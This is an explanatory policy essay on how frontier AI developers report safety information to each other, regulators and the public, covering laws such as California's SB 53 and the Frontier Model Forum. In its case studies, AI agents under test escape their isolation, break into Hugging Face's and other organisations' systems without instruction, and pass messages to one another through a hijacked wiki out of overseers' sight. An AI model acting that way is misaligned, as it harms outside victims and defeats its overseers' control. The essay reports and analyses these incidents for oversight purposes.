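# Goals of reporting safety information for frontier AI: what regulators, developers and the public each need to know

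## What frontier AI developers know and how they report it

Safety reporting in frontier AI is the sharing of what companies building the most capable AI models know about those models' risks with governments, each other or the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that standard changes every few months, several laws use a threshold of more than 10^26 computational operations in training (a one followed by 26 zeros), the figure in an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model partly by its danger, as a highly capable model that could pose severe risks to public safety. The developer is the company that trains the model, as distinct from the businesses that build products on it and the people who use those products.

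Anyone can try a released model and see what it does, but much of the information about its risks is not public. Only the developer has the full results of its own safety tests, including those that went badly. It knows what it is training now, with how much computing power and towards what objective. Its logs record attempted misuse and which attempts the safeguards stopped. Kolt and colleagues add cases where a company's own security or review procedures did not work or were not adopted, which companies have little reason to volunteer.

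Internal use is even harder to see from outside. Developers use models internally before release, and some models are never released. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They expect these models to be mostly more capable than anything available to the public, and say they may run with fewer safeguards. Companies also increasingly use these models to speed up their research, which leaves outsiders further behind.

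### The kinds of report

A safety framework is a developer's published policy, covering all its models, on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, made these practices mandatory for large developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill requires a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report, similar to a system card, for each released model. The bill required developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks, without setting a standard for how good their safety measures had to be.

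A risk assessment is a developer's judgment of how a model could cause serious harm and how likely that is. Companies may publish the assessment, keep it private or share a summary. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential channel for submitting summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models.

Incident reports go through the same channel. Each describes a single event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. These reports can contain very little detail; Arnold and Llerena point out that the American state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Finally, in a confidential briefing, a developer tells officials what it would rather not publish, perhaps because the details would help an attacker or a competitor.

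Much of this reporting is still voluntary in the United States. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal duty for developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### From hazard to harm

As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of "incident" for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and distinguished four stages. A *hazard* is a condition of the system itself that could lead to harm. A *situation* arises when the system meets an outside environment in which that condition matters. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that did. Wei and Heim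 use "incident" only for near misses and harm events, and call hazards and situations "issues".

Suppose that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, tends to delete files and start afresh whenever it gets stuck. That tendency is a hazard, even if the agent has never left its developer's test machines. A shop then gives the agent full access to its live customer database, which creates a situation. One night the agent gets stuck and issues a command to erase the database, but the command fails only because an engineer happens to have locked the database for maintenance. This is a near miss. A week later the agent issues the command again with no lock in place, and the records are erased. Wei and Heim include a similar case in their list of harms, in which a general-purpose AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

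The developer may have seen the tendency in testing, but only the shop knows about the database, the lock and the lost records. Unless somebody reports back, the developer can go on thinking the deletions are a quirk of its test machines, while the shop puts its loss down to bad luck. Public collections do little to connect what the two know, because they start late in the sequence of events. The AI Incident Database, the best known of them, already held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out vulnerabilities and near misses.

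### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. This was a control incident, an event in which an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed and breaches limits its operator set.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to find the upper limit of their abilities, and it meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The agents got past the controls that isolated them and looked for solutions online. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on the breach that they inferred Hugging Face might have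 some, and they broke in to get them. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did a smaller part.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. In Wei and Heim's terms this was a harm event, though a limited one, and it is fair to call it a near miss for something much worse.

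OpenAI had seen signs of the hazard more than six weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI's security staff repaired. But the people leading the repair did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, and the tests resumed. The agents later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

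Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. The company had detected and stopped an intrusion in which an autonomous agent system took many thousands of separate actions, and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose model the system used.

OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its investigators connected what they found to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays Reuters' somewhat different account. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its role after reading Hugging Face's 16 July post, and four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, said the two companies first spoke on 20 July. If both claims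 are right, OpenAI may have known for days before it made contact. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. The order of events is less in doubt. KQED reported that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

Governments learned of the breach in several ways. Rozen reported for Reuters that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July. OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the AI Office, the European Union's supervisor for general-purpose AI (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). California's official reporting channel was not used; a state official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also got into four accounts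 on four other online services during the same episode, and it promised to notify the services' owners.

More detail came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered what the documents contained and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside groups to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs from May, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

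California's attorney general has announced an investigation. The European Commission sent OpenAI a request for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the reply while preparing a formal investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales. Anthropic faces the same prospect because its Claude model attacked three organisations during tests.

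### What the reports are for

Kolt and colleagues give safety reporting three goals. The first is risk awareness. People need to know when and how AI fails to make it safer, and they must keep updating that knowledge because frontier models often develop abilities that nobody predicted. The second goal is better industry practices. A developer that learns of a new danger from a competitor can revise its safety framework or emergency plans before it meets the danger itself. A developer that expects outsiders to check its claims also has a reason to spend more on safety, which matters most for the least careful companies. The third goal is regulatory visibility. Officials need to see how the technology is developing to set sensible objectives for regulation and build the institutions to pursue them. Kolt and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation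 models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

This proposal relies more on analogies with aviation, healthcare and finance than on evidence from AI. Developers would share details of training and deployment only with governments, and information about risks and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. The general public would receive neither, and would benefit only indirectly, if officials and experts did their work.

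That is a reason to count public accountability as a separate goal. Holding someone answerable for a failure requires different facts than learning from it does. An engineer at another company wants to know how the agents behaved, while a customer or voter judging OpenAI wants to know who saw the signs in May and what they decided to do. The METR and Redwood analysis was useful to the engineer but, by agreement, did not examine the company's conduct. Wei and Heim also distinguish accountability from learning, and found that few reporting systems in other industries pursue both.

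Tracking harm should be treated separately because the developer may not be the one who notices it. In Kolt and colleagues' framework, reports start with developers, but other people suffer the harm. Hugging Face discovered its own breach. In another case from 2026, which came to light in September, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and filled it with roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the agents, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered among many parties, which suggests that a system relying only on developers' reports will miss some incidents even if the developers are honest.

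Reporting safety information serves four purposes: better risk decisions by developers, better-aimed regulation, public accountability and the tracking of harm. Risk awareness is hardly a goal by itself, since people want to know about a risk in order to do something about it. The four purposes lead to different questions about the Hugging Face breach. A safety engineer at a rival developer would want to know what to change in her own company's tests so that its agents do not do the same. A legislator would ask whether the law should cover models that a company uses only internally. Members of the public might ask why OpenAI carried on testing after its staff had seen agents break the rules in May. Anyone tracking harm would ask how many other organisations AI agents have entered unnoticed.

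## Reporting to help developers make better risk decisions

When a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can usually act before anyone else. It can retrain the model, tighten the safeguards or take the model offline the same day, while a regulator is still working out what happened. This is the best argument for sending safety information to developers first, in enough technical detail to act on. It is also an argument for not penalising the sender, because a company that expects a fine or a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet.

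The response to the Hugging Face breach shows how well such reporting can work. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three occasions when Claude had reached the internet during a test and got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic could have searched these records earlier, but OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search and showed it what to look for.

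### Writing down why a model is safe enough

Reports can also improve decisions inside the company that writes them. Before a developer trains, releases or holds back a model, someone senior has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, often with many test results but no clear account of what they show together. A safety case provides that account. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea spread from industries such as petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to ensure safety.

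In the example safety case, the objective is to keep the annual chance that a model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence includes tests for dangerous abilities, reports from outsiders who tried to draw them out, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release. The scope sets out when the argument holds, including who can use the model and how much improvement the developer has allowed for. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The burden of proof is on the developer, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. One team writes the case, a second internal team reviews it, and the leadership then decides.

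A safety case goes further than checking a model against the company's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon unless the model has strong safeguards. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that the model falls below that threshold and also that the threshold is set in the right place.

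Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes much the same form. Its chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that no one has noticed. If one did, Anthropic thinks its defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

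Anthropic supports each claim separately. For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, it cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, its view of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists ways it could be mistaken. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

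Laying out the argument like this makes it easier to see what has to change when a safeguard fails. In the report, Anthropic counts sandboxing, the isolation of a model from outside systems during training and testing, among the measures that block harm. But Claude got into those organisations' systems because a test environment that should have been sealed off was connected to the internet. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures.

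The system card also shows how evidence informed a release decision. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1, the version for general use, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic also kept filters that it knew would block some harmless requests. It offered Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in these areas, only to vetted users.

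The effect of the new misalignment rating is harder to see. Anthropic released the model anyway, and a rating that changes without affecting any decision is of limited use. A stronger test would be a published case in which a developer held a model back because the developer's own argument failed.

The August report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic had not released, so this kind of reporting can cover internal use. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He also points out that the report described the situation on 15 July, about a month before it came out, which "now seems like quite a while". Leaders need to see the argument about risk before they decide whether to let staff use such a model. Anthropic describes a review before internal deployment,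 and its published reports show outsiders the same reasoning later.

Critics in industries that already use safety cases say that a good case is very hard to write and review, so a bad one can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The worry seems reasonable for AI, where the people arguing that a model is safe usually work for the company that wants to sell it. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed. Since April, Anthropic has let the trust that helps govern it request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

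### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic learned about the danger in its tests from a public announcement, although the two companies already had a private channel for such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks, including the risk that models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

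The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal, manipulate or gain unauthorised access to a model, including information about who the attackers are and how they work.
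- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems. If Google sends Microsoft a new jailbreak, Microsoft can test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but cannot use the information to improve its products in other ways.

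The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. *Information sharing* is continuous, runs in several directions, and is meant to prevent future failures. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. *Incident response* is the urgent work of containing an incident and repairing the damage. In the Hugging Face case, telling other developers how the agents escaped would be information sharing. OpenAI's notice to the EU's AI Office was incident reporting, and its work with Hugging Face to close off the agents' access was incident response.

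The Forum separates sharing between companies from reporting to regulators because companies would tell competitors less if disclosing a problem to them automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum also prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings, a position that others in the debate over compulsory reporting dispute.

In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described the first year of the agreement. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May, the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

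All of this comes from the Forum itself, which has not said how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them or which flaws they fixed, so it is hard to judge how much difference the agreement made. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) provides some evidence that the companies use the channel. It cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs without permission.

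There is a safety argument for cooperating to stop distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. But the companies also have an obvious commercial interest in stopping it, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing failure when doing so had no commercial benefit.

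### Why only contributors should receive

Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information receive it. The rule addresses free-riding. Suppose that six developers each have one failure to report. A developer that reports loses 3 points, through embarrassment and the help it gives competitors, and each of the other five gains 1 point. If everyone reports, each developer gains 5 points and loses 3, so it ends up 2 ahead. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others report gains 5 points and loses none. All six may therefore keep quiet, and then nobody gains anything. Under the reciprocity rule, a silent developer gets 0, so it does better by reporting as long as the others do too.

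The example also shows two weaknesses in the rule. A developer could contribute something trivial and still receive everyone else's reports. And a developer far ahead of its rivals might value each of their reports at only half a point, so it would give up 3 points to receive 2.5 and would do better to stay out. The others may most need to hear about that developer's failures, because it meets new dangers first.

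Kolt and colleagues suggest several ways to make participation more attractive. Developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. This would discourage trivial contributions if someone could judge what counts as good faith. Reports to other developers could leave out the sender's name, although the tests described may reveal it, and with only six members the sender would often be easy to guess. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that regulators offer safe harbours, rules that shield companies from some legal consequences of what they report.

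Reciprocity can put the public at risk. The developer that the rule shuts out may be the careless one, and its model could fail in a way that its competitors already understood. OpenAI's public disclosure in July avoided this problem because any developer could read it and check its own tests.

### What another developer needs to know

A useful report to another developer explains what caused the failure, how to reproduce it and which safeguards worked. A follow-up in September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), illustrates the detail required. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as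 is normal in such tests. An engineer at another developer could check whether her company used the same partner or had made the same error, but she would also want to know whether the missing safeguards would have stopped Claude.

The follow-up is just as useful for learning how to search for such incidents. Anthropic had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.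 Other developers can learn from this to look for signs of a connection in the transcripts themselves, because a company's beliefs about which tests were online may be wrong.

Anthropic could report all of this without revealing how it builds Claude. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, an incident report to other developers would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. For cybersecurity, developers would exchange the results of their safety tests and accounts of models breaking into networks. Only governments would receive the lists of training datasets, hardware and data centre locations.

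This division works well for a faulty test environment but less well when the problem lies in the training. In its August report, Anthropic claims that the particular way it trained its models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced an undetected, pervasive misalignment. Without details of the training, a competitor could not check that claim or learn much from it if it proved false. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the latest methods for making a model behave as intended are both a safety measure and part of the product's quality, and they leave open whether competitors should receive them.

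### A club of six

The Forum's membership is narrow. Half of the twelve companies that METR counts as having published frameworks are not members, including xAI and NVIDIA, and no Chinese developer belongs. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share it with governments. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, these three Forum members hope to launch their own organisation by early 2027 to set AI safety standards without government oversight.

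The people AI systems harm aren't represented either. The Forum describes information sharing in general as including researchers, governments and civil society, but mentions "affected parties" only under incident response, after the harm has happened. A channel restricted to the six members would have excluded Hugging Face, which had the best early evidence of the July attack.

Members may also withhold information from one another. The warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in May seem to fall under the agreement's category of concerning capabilities, yet Anthropic says it began its review in response to the July disclosure. This does not prove that OpenAI failed to warn the other members, but in the clearest public case of one developer's failure helping another, the help came from a public announcement.

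The Forum defends keeping the group small and private by arguing that sharing depends on trust. Companies soon stop being candid if they fear that what they share will lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. This is plausible, and it would explain why the Forum started with its own members. But it supports keeping the raw details private better than it supports keeping the results private, since the Forum could publish the number of warnings and fixes without exposing any member.

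Antitrust law is another reason for caution, because competitors that exchange information can end up limiting competition. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked competition experts about agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, such as letters in which the Department of Justice reviews a plan in advance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

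After Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Warning a competitor about a jailbreak restricts competition far less than agreeing to delay a product, so antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle to sharing safety information than this dispute might suggest. The antitrust lawyer Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

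The Forum also defends the agreement's narrow scope, arguing that a few well-defined categories connect teams working on the same problem, spare them many irrelevant reports and keep companies willing to take part. That makes sense for jailbreaks, which one engineer can send to another to test within the hour. But the three categories cover models and attackers, with no obvious place for management failures. At OpenAI, for example, the signs from May never reached the people who led the July repair. A rival could learn as much from that breakdown in communication as from the technical details of the agents' escape. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell each other about internal procedures that failed.

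## Reporting to show governments what to regulate

*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators who want to regulate frontier AI. If they act early, they may lock in a rule that does not work, but if they wait until they know more, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

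New York nearly made the first mistake in 2025. An early version of its RAISE Act singled out models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released that January. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of AI rules, points out that the bill might not have covered small, powerful models built in other ways. Legislators removed the wording before the bill became law.

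The danger of waiting has also become clearer. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after California passed SB 53, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, risks that had previously been hypothetical.

A government that doesn't yet know what to regulate can start with a duty to report, which produces evidence for later rules. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a new capability is seriously dangerous, and that burdens and harms are measured in the same points. A strict rule prevents all the harm but imposes a burden of 10 points, whether or not it is needed. Having no rule leads to 30 points of harm if the capability is dangerous and none if it is harmless, an average of 7.5. A reporting duty imposes a burden of 1 point and shows whether the capability is dangerous. If it is, the government then adopts the strict rule, after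 a delay that does 4 points of harm. The average total is 1 plus a quarter of 14 (10 for the rule and 4 for the delay), or 4.5, which is lower than for either alternative.

That result assumes that officials act on the reports. If they never do, the average cost rises to 8.5, which is worse than having no rule. With these numbers, reporting is better than having no rule only if officials are more than 25% likely to act on a dangerous finding. Reporting is also worse than having no rule if the delay does more than 16 points of harm, instead of the 4 assumed here.

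### "Trust but verify"

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

The idea came out of the failure of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cites that report in its findings, and Newsom signed the bill three months after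 the report came out.

The Carnegie report is a guide to making such laws work. One of its writers now works at Cal OES, which receives reports under SB 53, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI. The approach also has support from people who are usually wary of regulation. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

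### From a report to a requirement

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can take control of the software that runs water-treatment plants. The developer tells a government agency what the model did, how often it succeeded, which tools it had and what each attempt cost. These results are only a first indication of what the model could do at a real plant, because the developer tested it on a simplified copy.

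Government specialists repeat the test on the control software that real plants use, which a private company might not be able to obtain. They also run it on other developers' models. Of 40 models on the market, three succeed. One of these falls below the compute threshold in the state laws, while several of the largest models fail.

The agency can now write a narrow rule. The developer of any model that passes the test must check the identity of customers who use it to look for software flaws, and must give plant operators access a month before general release to make repairs. The other 37 models need nothing extra. Without the report, legislators would probably have regulated models by size, which would have burdened large, harmless models and missed the small, dangerous one. Once the operators have fixed the flaws, the agency can drop the rule.

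In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find, on its own, thousands of flaws in major operating systems. CSIS reports that this led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release, for the first time under President Trump. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, signed agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

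On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It creates a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can also work with officials to choose partners whose early access would help protect critical infrastructure.

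This is the best example so far of safety information changing a government's policy. The US government had learned of a specific danger, and it used that danger, rather than model size, to define which models it wanted to see. But participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The details are also hard to examine. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the testing standards were classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the government had finished the voluntary framework but not released it. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered or who could read it. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system,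 despite the order's wording.

Binding export controls also changed that summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department later withdrew the controls after a national security review with the company, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

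The Commerce Department said it had evaluated the risk of "diversion", meaning that the models would reach people who should not have them. Better information therefore seems to have led the government to lift the rule. The rule was narrow, covering only two named models, but it still disrupted access to both. Mayer Brown reports that the department authorised release to specific trusted partners before lifting the controls.

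### What governments have asked to see

The 2023 executive order was compulsory, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with the voluntary order of June 2026. Since the 2023 order, three states and the European Union have introduced their own reporting systems.

| Measure | Who is covered | Documents owed, besides incident reports | Recipient | Start |
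|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers training, or planning to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | Federal government, through the Commerce Department | October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each released model; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The public; Cal OES for the internal-use summaries | 1 January 2026 |
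| New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | Safety framework; transparency report for each released model | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same thresholds as California | The same three documents as California, plus a registration statement and a yearly outside audit | The public; the state's emergency management agency; the attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
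| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it and have a model above 10^25 operations, or one that the AI Office designates | Safety framework; model report before release | The AI Office | August 2025 |

California's law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), came first and was the model for the other two states. It took effect in January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as one more piece of a "patchwork", partly because only Illinois requires audits. The first description fits the documents themselves better, since a developer could send much the same framework to all three states.

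The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* first requires large developers to register with the state, starting in January 2027. They must give their name, office locations, owners and a contact for officials. These details are useful if something goes wrong, but they give officials no information about the models. The duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later.

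The European system covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it sets out how a developer can meet its legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's model report resembles a safety case because the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

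The measures also differ in how early a government learns about a model. The 2023 order gave the US government notice of training runs before they began. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which can be before training ends. The Illinois law has no such requirement. Its transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others, which leaves officials little time to prepare.

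### Internal use and automated research

Illinois does not require a transparency report on a model that its developer never releases. The state relies instead on summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must submit these summaries every three months, unless it sets a different "reasonable schedule" and tells the state in writing.

Three months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Even the one-month lag in Anthropic's August risk report was noticeable. The reporting schedule matters most when a company uses its models to build their successors, because the next model may be in use before officials read about the previous one. In the earlier calculation, the delay in this case does enough harm to cancel the advantage of reporting.

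Singer and colleagues say California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster. SB 53's successors have not clearly done so. The enacted Illinois law requires frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around its developer's oversight, but its framework section does not mention AI research. As introduced, another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required developers to explain how they manage the risk of using models for AI research in ways that could make a catastrophe materially more likely.

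In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the plan would give the federal government a closer view of this work while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with developers.

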